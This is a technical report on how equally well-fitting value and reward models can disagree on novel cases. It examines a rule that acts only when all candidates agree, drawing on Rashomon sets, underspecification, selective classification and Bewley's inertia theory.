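# Rashomon sets and underspecification as the source of disagreement among value models

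## Equally good models and the rule of acting only when all agree

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call the collection of such models a Rashomon set, and machine-learning researchers call a training procedure underspecified when it could return any of several of them. A value model is a function that scores or ranks options by how good they are. If several value models match the human judgements in their training data equally well, those judgements give no basis for trusting one over another, and the models may rank options differently when the options don't resemble that data. A cautious designer might let a system act only when every candidate model rates the action acceptable. How often such a system could act in unfamiliar situations depends on how much the candidates disagree there.

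### Reward models

The main trained example of a value model is the reward model, which developers train on human judgements to score the outputs of another model, usually a language model. The judgements mostly come in pairs. A person reads a prompt $x$ and two responses and picks the better one, and the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. (Automatic checks and other language models can also supply the choices, as *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, notes.) To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that one item beats another. With $r(x,y)$ as the score of a response,

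$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a typical recipe. The developers took a language model with 72 billion parameters, added a linear layer that outputs a single number, and trained it for one pass through the preference data.

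The formula depends only on the gap between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt leaves those gaps unchanged, so two reward models can output very different scores and still rank the responses the same way. That difference is harmless, but this section is about disagreements over rankings, where one model scores response A above response B and another scores B above A.

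Developers check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response a person preferred, measured on pairs set aside during training. This accuracy can be low. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers trained reward models on human ratings of hypotheses. The best of five candidates matched the human preference on about 61% of held-out pairs and the weakest on near 58.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

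Some of the shortfall may come from the labels. People make these choices under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable labellers may disagree, and that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Held-out accuracy therefore measures how often the model agrees with the labellers on pairs like the ones they labelled, but not how it scores anything else.

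### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Rashomon sets are named after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses to the same incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. The statistician Breiman (2001) borrowed the name to describe how, in data analysis, many functions in a class often reach about the same minimum error. His simplest example is a linear regression limited to five of thirty available variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

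Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the idea a formal definition. Fix a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss function $L$ that measures error on a data point $Z$, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$. The Rashomon set for a tolerance $\epsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f,Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}},Z) + \epsilon \}$$

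In this report, a Rashomon set is all the models in a given class whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest error achievable in that class. Singh and Castillo (2026) also use the lowest-error model as the reference in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. Fisher and colleagues allow any benchmark as the reference, such as a decision rule already in use at a hospital.

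The expectation in the definition is taken over the training distribution, so a model in the set must do well on average over inputs from that distribution (familiar cases). Its answers on inputs unlike these (novel cases) can be anything the class $\mathcal{F}$ allows.

Models with nearly equal average accuracy can still conflict on individual familiar cases, which Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) named predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They also proved a limit on it. When two yes-or-no classifiers conflict on a case, one of them must be wrong, so the share of conflicts cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most $2\hat{R} + \epsilon$, where $\hat{R}$ is the error of the best model. The limit also applies to reward models, because choosing the better of two responses is a yes-or-no question. Two reward models with 5% error can conflict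 on at most 10% of familiar pairs. For two with 39% error, like the best one for hypotheses, the limit is 78%, which constrains them very little.

A toy example from Marx and colleagues reaches the cap. It has 100 points in four groups of 25, arranged so that a straight dividing line can classify at most three groups correctly. Four classifiers each get a different group wrong. Each is 75% accurate, any two disagree on 50 points, and all four agree on none. A system that acted only when all four agreed would never act, even on its training data, while a majority vote would be right on every point.

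Real datasets can have many good models, but how much those models conflict varies from one dataset to another. In ProPublica's dataset on COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but conflicted with it on over 17% of individuals. Singh and Castillo studied about 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia and found that similarly accurate models can agree far more than the worst-case mathematics guarantees.

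Most of this literature is about familiar cases or models' explanations. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviewed 80 papers and found that only about 24% covered anything besides conflicting predictions and explanations. Differences in how well models perform outside the training distribution are one of several topics in that 24%.

### Underspecification and structural failure

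In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance on the training distribution. If those predictors behave differently elsewhere, a procedure that selects only by performance on familiar cases provides no basis for choosing among them.

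D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is an epidemic forecast. The standard model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts determine that difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ individually. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ per day with $D = 10$ days and $\beta = 1.2$ per day with $D = 1$ day both give growth of 0.2 per day, so the two curves start out the same. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the same model they fitted, so the model class was exactly right. The forecast still depended on the arbitrary starting value for $D$, because the early data could not determine it.

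D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, treats underspecification and the Rashomon effect as one phenomenon under two names. The terms differ slightly here. A Rashomon set contains every well-fitting model in the class, including models that no training run would find, while underspecification concerns only the models that training could return. Researchers usually sample these by retraining with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data.

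Underspecification is one of two ways in which a model can do well in testing and badly in use. D'Amour and colleagues call the other a structural failure, in which a model fits the training data better by relying on the wrong feature. They cite a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the label, and a network that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out images, even though there would be no ink in use. Retraining does not help here, since any network that fits the data well is likely to use the markings. When a procedure is underspecified, the data contain too little information to separate a good predictor from a bad one, and retrained models go wrong in different ways. Retraining can therefore help to distinguish the two kinds of failure, and D'Amour and colleagues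 built their experiments on it.

The same contrast applies to reward models. Suppose that labellers favour long answers. Length then predicts the labels, and twenty reward models trained on those labels should all learn to reward padding. This is a shared error, a mistake that all the candidates make, so their agreement does not reveal it. Now suppose that in every pair the more honest answer is also the more polite one. The labels then give no way to separate honesty from politeness, and the twenty models might each weigh the two differently. Their conflicts would appear only on answers that are honest but rude, or polite but dishonest.

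### The unanimity rule

Someone who has several equally good value models and does not know which is right could pick one, but the choice would then depend on the random seed. A common alternative is to average them. D'Amour doubts that this works in general, because when several contradictory causal models fit the same observations, their average is rarely the right answer.

Given candidate value models $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the unanimity rule ranks option $a$ above option $b$ only if $v_i(a) > v_i(b)$ for every $i$. If the candidates disagree, the rule doesn't rank the options, and a default applies, which may be to keep the status quo, abstain, or ask a person. The rule needs no probabilities for the candidates and no common scale for their scores. If the correct value model is among the candidates, every ranking the rule produces is correct, because the correct model must agree with it.

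Adding a candidate model to the set can remove verdicts but never create them, so a designer who widens the set to make sure it includes the correct model also makes the rule fall back on its default more often.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, described the underlying need early on in a research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). The first problem it lists is "inductive ambiguity identification", which means training a system to detect cases that its training data leave under-determined and to notify people of them. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues expect that systems will have to learn human values from examples, and that people will need to know when the examples don't settle a case. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the written version of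 a talk on the agenda, gives the example of a classifier whose training images contain only house cats and dogs. The classifier may have no way to infer that wild cats are cats, and ideally it would flag a picture of one as ambiguous.

Taylor and colleagues discuss "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which is essentially the unanimity rule for classifiers. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced it in 2008. The learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and answers only when they agree to within a small margin. Otherwise it reports that the case is ambiguous, and a person supplies the label, which can rule out hypotheses. In the simplest version, with $N$ hypotheses and noise-free labels, the label eliminates at least one hypothesis whenever the hypotheses disagree at all, so the learner asks at most $N-1$ times. Asking a person by default can therefore make the rule's inaction temporary, provided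 that the person knows the answer.

According to both MIRI texts, efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets or linear functions of few variables, and the guarantees hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct. Neural networks do not obviously meet either condition.

Retrained copies of a model can also all make the same error, as in a parable that Taylor and colleagues retell. The US army supposedly trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but it learned to tell sunny days from cloudy days because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days. Tank type and brightness both fit the data, so the Rashomon set could include a correct classifier. But brightness is easier to learn, and a hundred retrained networks might all have relied on it and classified an American tank in sunshine as Soviet. A collection of retrained copies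 can be much narrower than the Rashomon set, and the unanimity rule protects only against errors that at least one model in the collection avoids.

### Three propositions and two measures

The case that underspecification cripples the unanimity rule runs together three propositions:

1. Candidate value models fit the available human judgements equally well.
2. They agree on familiar cases and split on novel ones.
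3. The unanimity rule is therefore inert where decisions matter most: it gives no verdict and leaves the default in place.

Each proposition needs its own evidence. Testing the first requires comparing the candidates' accuracy on the same held-out judgements. Two reward models from different companies may disagree because their labellers wanted different things, not because of underspecification. Either of the two claims in the second proposition can fail. The four classifiers of Marx and colleagues fit equally well but conflict on the training data, while networks that all rely on ink make the same mistake on a novel case. Testing the second proposition therefore requires scoring the same set of models on both training and novel cases.

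The third proposition does not follow from the second. Candidates can disagree on most novel comparisons and still all rank a disastrous option last, which is enough for the rule to exclude it. The third proposition also assumes that the most important decisions are novel, which may often be true but is a separate claim.

Testing the third proposition requires two measures. Coverage is the share of cases on which the rule gives a verdict, and precision is the share of its verdicts that are correct. If a rule faces 1,000 comparisons, gives 400 verdicts and gets 380 of them right, its coverage is 40% and its precision 95%. A rule is inert when its coverage is near zero. A rule can also have high coverage and low precision. The hundred tank networks would have had full coverage and would have been wrong about every American tank in sunshine. Precision is much harder to measure than coverage,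 which requires only the candidates' rankings. To measure precision, we also need correct answers to compare the verdicts with, and people may not agree on the correct answer to a novel question of value.

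## Theory: on which cases must all well-fitting models agree?

For simple classes of models, we can prove before training any model which cases all well-fitting models must answer the same way. The clearest results come from work on translating questions into database queries. In *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016) set out to build a system that either translates a question correctly or returns "don't know". Their motivating example is a user asking how many painkillers to take, who is better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

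### The safe set

Khani and colleagues treat a question, such as "area of Ohio", as a collection of words and its translation as a collection of database terms, here *area* and *OH*. A model assigns zero or more terms to each word and translates a question by adding up the terms for its words. The training data pair whole questions with whole translations, so they do not specify which word produced which term.

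Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of models and $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ the training examples. The consistent set contains every model that fits all the examples:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{M \in \mathcal{M} : M(x_i) = y_i \text{ for all } i\}$$

This is a Rashomon set with a tolerance of zero, for data that some model in the class fits perfectly. The safe set contains the inputs on which all consistent models give the same output:

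$$\mathcal{F} = \{x : M(x) = M'(x) \text{ for all } M, M' \in \mathcal{C}\}$$

The system answers on the safe set and returns "don't know" everywhere else. Its precision is 100% if the class contains the correct model $M^*$ and the training translations are right. As in the proof for the unanimity rule, $M^*$ fits every training example, so it belongs to $\mathcal{C}$. If all members of $\mathcal{C}$ give the same output on an input $x$, that output must therefore be $M^*(x)$. The proof doesn't depend on where $x$ came from, so it covers novel inputs and inputs chosen by an adversary.

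No other rule with this guarantee can have higher coverage. Outside the safe set, at least two consistent models give different outputs and either could be correct, so a system that answered anyway would sometimes be wrong.

If the models can use any real numbers as weights, there is a simple test for safety, which Khani and colleagues prove as their Proposition 4. An input is safe exactly when it is a linear combination of training inputs, meaning that adding and subtracting multiples of training inputs can produce it. Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $S$, the training outputs as the rows of $T$, and the model as a matrix $M$, so that $M$ fits the data when $SM = T$. If $x$ is a combination $\alpha^\top S$ of the training inputs, then

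$$xM = \alpha^\top S M = \alpha^\top T$$

The right-hand side does not contain $M$, so every fitting model gives the same output for $x$. If $x$ is not such a combination, there is a vector $b$ with $Sb = 0$ and $xb \neq 0$. Adding any nonzero multiple of $b$ to a column of $M$ leaves the training outputs unchanged but changes the output for $x$.

Suppose the training questions are "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". The question "area of Ohio" is new, but it equals "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa", and the same sum on the translations gives *area* and *OH*. Every fitting model must therefore translate it correctly. Fitting models need not agree on a question containing "population", because no training question contains that word.

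The consistent set is usually infinite, but checking whether all its models agree on an input takes little computation. Khani and colleagues show that comparing two models is enough, provided that the second is drawn at random around the first, from a distribution that varies in every direction the data leave open. Two such models give the same output on an unsafe input with probability zero. Retraining a neural network with new seeds does not guarantee that the models will differ on unsafe inputs, because every run may find the same easy solution, as in the tank parable.

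Khani and colleagues tested the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography, using 600 for training and 280 for testing. Precision was 100%. The system recovered the right terms for 70% of the test questions. In 84% of those cases, there was only one way to assemble the terms into a query, so it produced complete queries for 59% of the test questions. The 70% and 59% are recall figures, which equal coverage when no answer is wrong. The best existing system reached 91.1% on both precision and recall, but without a guarantee.

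The perfect precision is somewhat surprising, because the meaning of a real question is not simply the sum of its words. But Khani and colleagues had adapted the method to the data. They used pairs of words as units, since "largest" means *longest* for a river and *biggest* for a city, and they dropped training questions that didn't fit the model exactly. Zero errors in about 165 complete queries is also compatible with a true error rate of nearly 2%. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and even on these familiar cases, requiring all fitting models to agree left 41% of questions without a complete query.

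### A value model with one untested feature

The same reasoning applies to a value model that adds up the features of an option. Let an option have three features and the score

$$v(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

and let the status quo be $(0,0,0)$, with a score of 0. People have compared many options, but the third feature was 0 in all of them. Assume that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that there are enough comparisons to measure the frequencies precisely. If people choose $(1,0,0)$ over the status quo 88% of the time, the gap in scores is 2. If they choose $(0,1,0)$ over the status quo only 27% of the time, the gap is −1. Every fitting model then has the weights $(2, -1, t)$, and the data place no restriction on $t$.

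All of these models give the familiar option $(3,1,0)$ a score of $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$. They give the novel option $(3,1,k)$ a score of $5 + kt$. If $t$ can lie anywhere from −10 to 10, the lowest score for the novel option is $5 - 10|k|$, so all the models rank it above the status quo only when $|k| < 0.5$.

| Option | Scores across all fitting models | Unanimous verdict against the status quo |
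|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 5 | better |
| (3, 1, 0.3) | 2 to 8 | better |
| (3, 1, 1) | −5 to 15 | none |
| (−20, 5, 2) | −65 to −25 | worse |

By Proposition 4, the score of $(3,1,0.3)$ is not safe, because no combination of training options has a non-zero third feature. But the unanimity rule depends only on which option scores higher, and all the models agree on that. This agreement depends on limiting the size of $t$ to 10. If $t$ could be any number, the models would disagree for every non-zero $k$. The comparisons don't limit $t$, so the limit has to come from the choice of model class or from a training method that penalises large weights.

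In the last row, the third feature is further from the training data than in any other row, and the models' scores differ by 40 points. All the models still reject the option because its first two features make it so bad. A unanimity rule can therefore exclude some disasters that lie far from the training data, provided they are bad enough on the features that the data does cover.

A comparison between two options depends only on how they differ. The options $(3,1,4)$ and $(1,0,4)$ are both far from the training data, and the models disagree about whether either beats the status quo. But the third feature is the same in both, so it cancels out, and every model scores the first option 3 points higher. If all the available options share whatever is new about the situation, the rule can still rank them.

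Coverage falls as options differ on more untested features at once. Suppose one option has a known advantage of 5 points over another, and the two also differ by 0.1 on each of several untested features, with weights again between −10 and 10. Each untested feature can then shift the comparison by up to 1 point. Four such features can't cancel the advantage, so all well-fitting models must still prefer the first option, but five can cancel it.

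Linear models also make extrapolation look easier than it is, because in a more flexible class, well-fitting models can disagree even about an unusual amount of a familiar feature. If the first feature was always 0, 1, 2 or 3 in training, then adding $c\,x_1(x_1-1)(x_1-2)(x_1-3)$ to the score changes no scores in the training data, so the data don't restrict $c$. At $x_1 = 4$, this term adds $24c$. Neural networks are far more flexible than this polynomial, and which of the possible extensions they learn depends on the training method.

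When the default is to ask a person, a linear learner doesn't have to ask often. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) describes a "Knows What It Knows" method for data without noise. The learner answers if the new input is a linear combination of earlier inputs. Otherwise it abstains, receives the correct value and adds the input to its training set. With $n$ features, it abstains at most $n$ times. In the example, one exact score for $(3,1,1)$ would determine $t$ and end the disagreement.

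### Near-ties and unvaried directions

The example so far assumed a perfect fit, but real reward models only fit their data approximately, and a Rashomon set allows for this with its tolerance $\epsilon$. For exact outputs, the tolerance is fatal. If the weights can be any real numbers and the fit has some slack, then a small enough change to any weight still gives an acceptable model. Khani and colleagues point out that the models are then unanimous on no input at all. (With whole-number weights the safe set only shrinks, because a whole number can't change by a tiny amount.)

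Rankings hold up better. Suppose that the data determine the first two weights only to within 0.1, so that $w_1$ lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and $w_2$ between −1.1 and −0.9. The score of $(3,1,0)$ now ranges from 4.6 to 5.4, but every model still ranks it above the status quo. The option $(1, 1.9, 0)$ has a score of 0.1 under the original weights and a range from −0.19 to 0.39, so the models split over it. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the differences between two options on the three features. If the weights can vary independently within their limits, the models rank the two options unanimously exactly when

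$$|2d_1 - d_2| > 0.1\,(|d_1| + |d_2|) + 10\,|d_3|$$

The left side is the known gap between the options, and each term on the right is a source of disagreement. The term $0.1(|d_1|+|d_2|)$ accounts for disagreement on near-ties, where the known gap is so small that slight differences in the weights reverse the ranking. Near-ties occur among familiar cases. The term $10|d_3|$ comes from a direction in which the training data never varied, so it is zero for every pair like those in training.

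More data of the same kind reduces the disagreement over near-ties. Quadrupling the sample typically halves statistical error, which would reduce the 0.1 to 0.05 but leave the 10 unchanged. Near-ties also tend to matter less, because each model scores the two options almost equally, so either choice loses little by that model's scores. Over $(3,1,1)$, by contrast, the models range from a loss of 5 to a gain of 15.

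The rate at which two reward models disagree is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of their score gaps. Near-ties can explain conflict on 20% of pairs if both models give tiny gaps on those pairs. If both gaps are large, and training on more comparisons of the same kind doesn't reduce the conflict, the more likely cause is a direction in which the training comparisons don't vary.

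Noise also makes it harder for a learner to tell which directions the data have left undetermined. Balsubramani notes that a linear learner with noisy data must judge this from how much the earlier inputs varied in each direction. The limit on abstentions rises from $n$, the number of features, to roughly $n^3/\epsilon^4$, where $\epsilon$ here is the error the learner may make when it answers. With ten features and an allowed error of 0.1, the limit is 10 abstentions without noise and on the order of 10 million with it, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case limit, so the real number could be much lower.

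### When different rewards fit the same data

Reward-learning researchers call this problem partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask whether the ambiguity matters for a given use of the reward. It is harmless if all the rewards that fit unlimited data equally well lead to the same result, such as the same best course of action.

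Adding a constant to every score for a prompt passes this test, since it doesn't change how the responses rank. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that one can remove this ambiguity by fixing the score of a reference response, as the example above did for the status quo. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe such a shift as the only ambiguity in ordinary preference learning. Other ambiguities arise when people weigh several objectives and can call two options incomparable.

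Inferring rewards from behaviour leaves much more undetermined. In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer the reward that behaviour is meant to maximise. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is equally good.

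Two value models can recommend the same policy in one environment and different policies in another. Suppose a person can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action with two equally likely outcomes, A and B. One model scores A at 10 and B at −10, and the other reverses these scores. The risky action has an average value of 0 under both models, so both recommend the safe one, and seeing the person choose it doesn't distinguish them. If the environment changes so that the risky action leads to A 90% of the time, its average value becomes 8 under the first model and −8 under the second. The first model then recommends the risky action, while the second still recommends the safe one.

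Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data leave open how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes, then the learned reward can imply any average reward for that action once the probabilities of those outcomes change. The result applies only when rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

A direct comparison of outcomes A and B would have settled the example, and in general pairwise preferences are far less ambiguous than behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of all possible sequences of events, with noise that follows the Bradley-Terry model, determine the reward of every possible event. The comparisons do not constrain the reward of impossible events at all, which is another direction in which the data do not vary. This matters if a later environment makes those events possible. Skalse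 and colleagues add that if training and use involve very different situations, the learned reward will depend mostly on the biases of the learning algorithm.

Noise makes the comparisons more informative, because how often people choose one option over another indicates the size of the gap between them, whereas error-free choices reveal only the order. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 1.5 rank three outcomes the same way as scores of 0, 1 and 10. But a coin flip between the worst and the best outcome is worth 0.75 under the first model and 5 under the second, so the first ranks the middle outcome above the coin flip and the second ranks it below. The weights 2 and −1 in the three-feature example also came from choice frequencies, and they would be wrong if people's errors followed a different pattern from the one assumed.

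More varied data can reduce the ambiguity of behaviour. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that it helps to observe someone with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future. The ambiguity also depends on the person's skill. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still discovering what they like. If an observer can assume only that this person's choices become nearly optimal on average, the observer can learn their best action but not how they value the alternatives. A film service could learn that a user likes thrillers most but have no basis for a suggestion if thrillers were unavailable.

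The ambiguity is deeper if the observer doesn't know how well people's choices reflect their values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. Any reward fits any behaviour if one chooses the planner to match. For example, someone who competently maximises a reward $R$ behaves exactly like someone whose reward is $-R$ but who competently minimises it. If a set of candidates contains both $R$ and $-R$, then whenever one ranks $a$ above $b$ the other ranks $b$ above $a$, so the unanimity rule never ranks one option above another.

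Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the perverse ones. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few extra symbols in a programming language, and some degenerate explanations are simpler than the sensible one. Their argument is partly informal, since simplicity depends on the language. Observing more environments doesn't necessarily help either. The remaining solution is to assume something about how choices relate to values, which they call a normative assumption because observation alone can't justify it.

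Reward models already rely on an assumption about how people's choices relate to their values. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people usually choose the better option, which rules out $-R$ and so makes it possible for all well-fitting models to agree on a case. But it also rules out subtler alternatives, such as that labellers favour long answers because of a bias they would disown, so a reward model trained in the usual way can only treat length as valuable.

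### How much an abstaining learner can cover

Theorists of selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer, have calculated how large the safe region is for new cases from the training distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study the unanimity rule for yes-or-no questions. For a finite class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ models and $m$ training cases, they show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

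$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,O\!\left(|\mathcal{F}| + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Doubling the training data halves the guaranteed maximum share of cases without a verdict. On familiar cases, then, the rule can approach full coverage.

There is no such guarantee for infinite classes. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that even for linear classifiers, some distributions force any learner that must never be wrong to abstain on everything. For example, if the points are spread around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. So even if every training point is a "no", some classifier that fits them all labels the next point "yes", and more training points on the circle don't help. But for data from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, coverage does approach 100% as the sample grows.

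Balsubramani discusses a finite class with the same difficulty, which can be restated in terms of values. Suppose that exactly one of $2^{20}$ possible actions, about a million, is disastrous, and that each candidate model picks out a different action as the disastrous one. For any given action, one model predicts disaster and all the others predict no disaster, so the unanimity rule approves nothing. If it asks a person every time, it may have to ask 1,048,575 times before it is sure. A system that approved everything would make only one mistake, which would be approving the disastrous action.

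Tolerating a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often a method must abstain. For any set of $N$ candidates that includes the correct one, Balsubramani describes a method that makes at most $k$ mistakes and abstains at most $(k+1)N^{1/(k+1)}$ times. In this example, where $N = 2^{20}$, allowing one mistake lowers the limit from about a million abstentions to 2,048. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the mistake could be, and anyone choosing a rule for acting when models disagree has to make that judgment.

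*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extends abstention to cases from outside the training distribution. A learner faces $T$ cases in sequence. Some come from a fixed distribution, an adversary inserts any number of others, and the learner isn't told which are which. Wrong answers count as errors, and so does abstaining on an ordinary case, but abstaining on an inserted case does not. For a broad range of model classes, and an adversary who picks the cases in advance, the paper's algorithm keeps both kinds of error to a share of cases that shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

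Yu and Blanchard prove that for some simple classes, any learner facing a million cases and the worst adversary can expect at least 31 wrong answers or at least 500 needless abstentions. A learner can make fewer mistakes by abstaining more often.

The guarantee also doesn't penalize abstaining on inserted cases, so a learner could satisfy it while abstaining on every novel case, and those are the cases that matter for the unanimity rule. Yu and Blanchard regard this exemption as essentially necessary because no learner can do much against arbitrary inputs. The positive results on coverage therefore concern cases like those in training. For novel cases, coverage depends on details like those in the three-feature example, such as which features varied in the data and how large the untested weights can be.

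### What the theorems assume

The guarantees hold only if the data come from the process the learner assumes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human choices rarely follow an assumed pattern exactly. The guarantees also require agreement among all the models that fit, or among a sample diverse enough to represent them. A handful of retrained networks may not be diverse enough.

The most important assumption is that the class contains the correct model. Without it, we can't expect a learner never to be wrong. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) shows that, even then, a learner free to abstain can match the best model in the class on the cases it answers. If the best model is wrong about some of those cases, the learner will be too.

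A small change to the three-feature example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the third feature is harmful in proportion to the first, so that the correct value is $2x_1 - x_2 - 5x_1x_3$. The third feature was 0 throughout training, so the linear models still fit perfectly. They give the novel option $(3,1,0.4)$ scores between 1 and 9 and unanimously rank it above the status quo, although its correct value is $5 - 6 = -1$.

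A designer could widen the class by adding a term $u\,x_1x_3$, with $u$ between −5 and 5. This adds the correct model to the candidates and removes the false verdict, because the lowest score for $(3,1,k)$ falls to $5 - 25|k|$. But it also shrinks the range in which all the models approve, from $k$ below 0.5 to $k$ below 0.2. And the designer couldn't discover the extra term from the training comparisons, since it is zero in all of them.

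## Theory: what an agent does when its value models disagree

When well-fitting value models disagree about an option, a system that relies on them still has to do something. Under the unanimity rule, it takes the default action.

### A ranking with gaps

In the three-feature example, the option $(3,1,1)$ scores $5+t$, and the models disagree about whether it beats the status quo because the data don't determine the weight $t$. The option $(4,1,1)$ scores 2 points more under every model, but the models still disagree about whether it beats the status quo. This is different from a tie, which any small improvement to one of the options would break.

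The standard theory of rational choice rules out such gaps by assuming completeness, which means that a person always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok dropped this assumption and kept the other usual axioms. They proved that an essentially unique set of utility functions can then represent the person's preferences between lotteries. The person prefers one lottery to another when all the functions in the set favour it, as under the unanimity rule.

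An agent that fills the gaps arbitrarily can harm itself. Suppose it exchanges $(4,1,1)$ for the status quo, and then exchanges the status quo for $(3,1,1)$. Neither exchange contradicts the unanimous ranking, but the agent ends up 2 points worse off under every model. It could avoid this by making only exchanges that all the models favour.

### Bewley's inertia assumption

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, built a theory of choice around that refusal. The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's decision maker has a set $\Pi$ of admissible probability distributions and prefers option $x$ to option $y$ only if $x$ has the higher expected value under all of them:

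$$x \succ y \iff \mathbb{E}_\pi[x] > \mathbb{E}_\pi[y] \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi$$

Bewley then adds the inertia assumption, which says that the decision maker keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative to it. Suppose a bet pays 10 if a new product succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, and the admissible probabilities of success run from 30% to 50%. The expected value then lies between −1.2 and 2, so the decision maker declines. They also decline the other side of the bet, whose expected value lies between −2 and 1.2. Bewley uses this to explain why people who disagree about the future seldom bet on it. Two such people would bet on an event only if the lowest probability one assigns to it exceeds the highest the other assigns.

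Bewley acknowledges that inertia is an extra assumption, which is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it, since choosing an option that one can't compare with the status quo would be equally rational. The theory also needs a definition of the status quo. In one of Bewley's three versions, it is the plan that the person was already following when an unforeseen option appeared, and keeping to a plan can involve a lot of action. If a ship's autopilot has value models that disagree about an unfamiliar object ahead, inertia in this sense means holding course.

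Inertia can also leave a person without useful protection. In Bewley's example, someone will earn 3 in a bad state and 5 in a good one, and puts the probability of the bad state between 1/6 and 1/3. They borrow 2, leaving 1 or 3 after repayment. An insurer then offers 2 units in the bad state for every unit given up in the good one. With Bewley's utility function, buying a little insurance helps if the probability of the bad state is 1/3 but hurts if it is 1/6, so the person buys none. If they had foreseen that the insurer might make an offer, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to insure. Bewley shows that this combined change is an improvement under every probability in the person's range.

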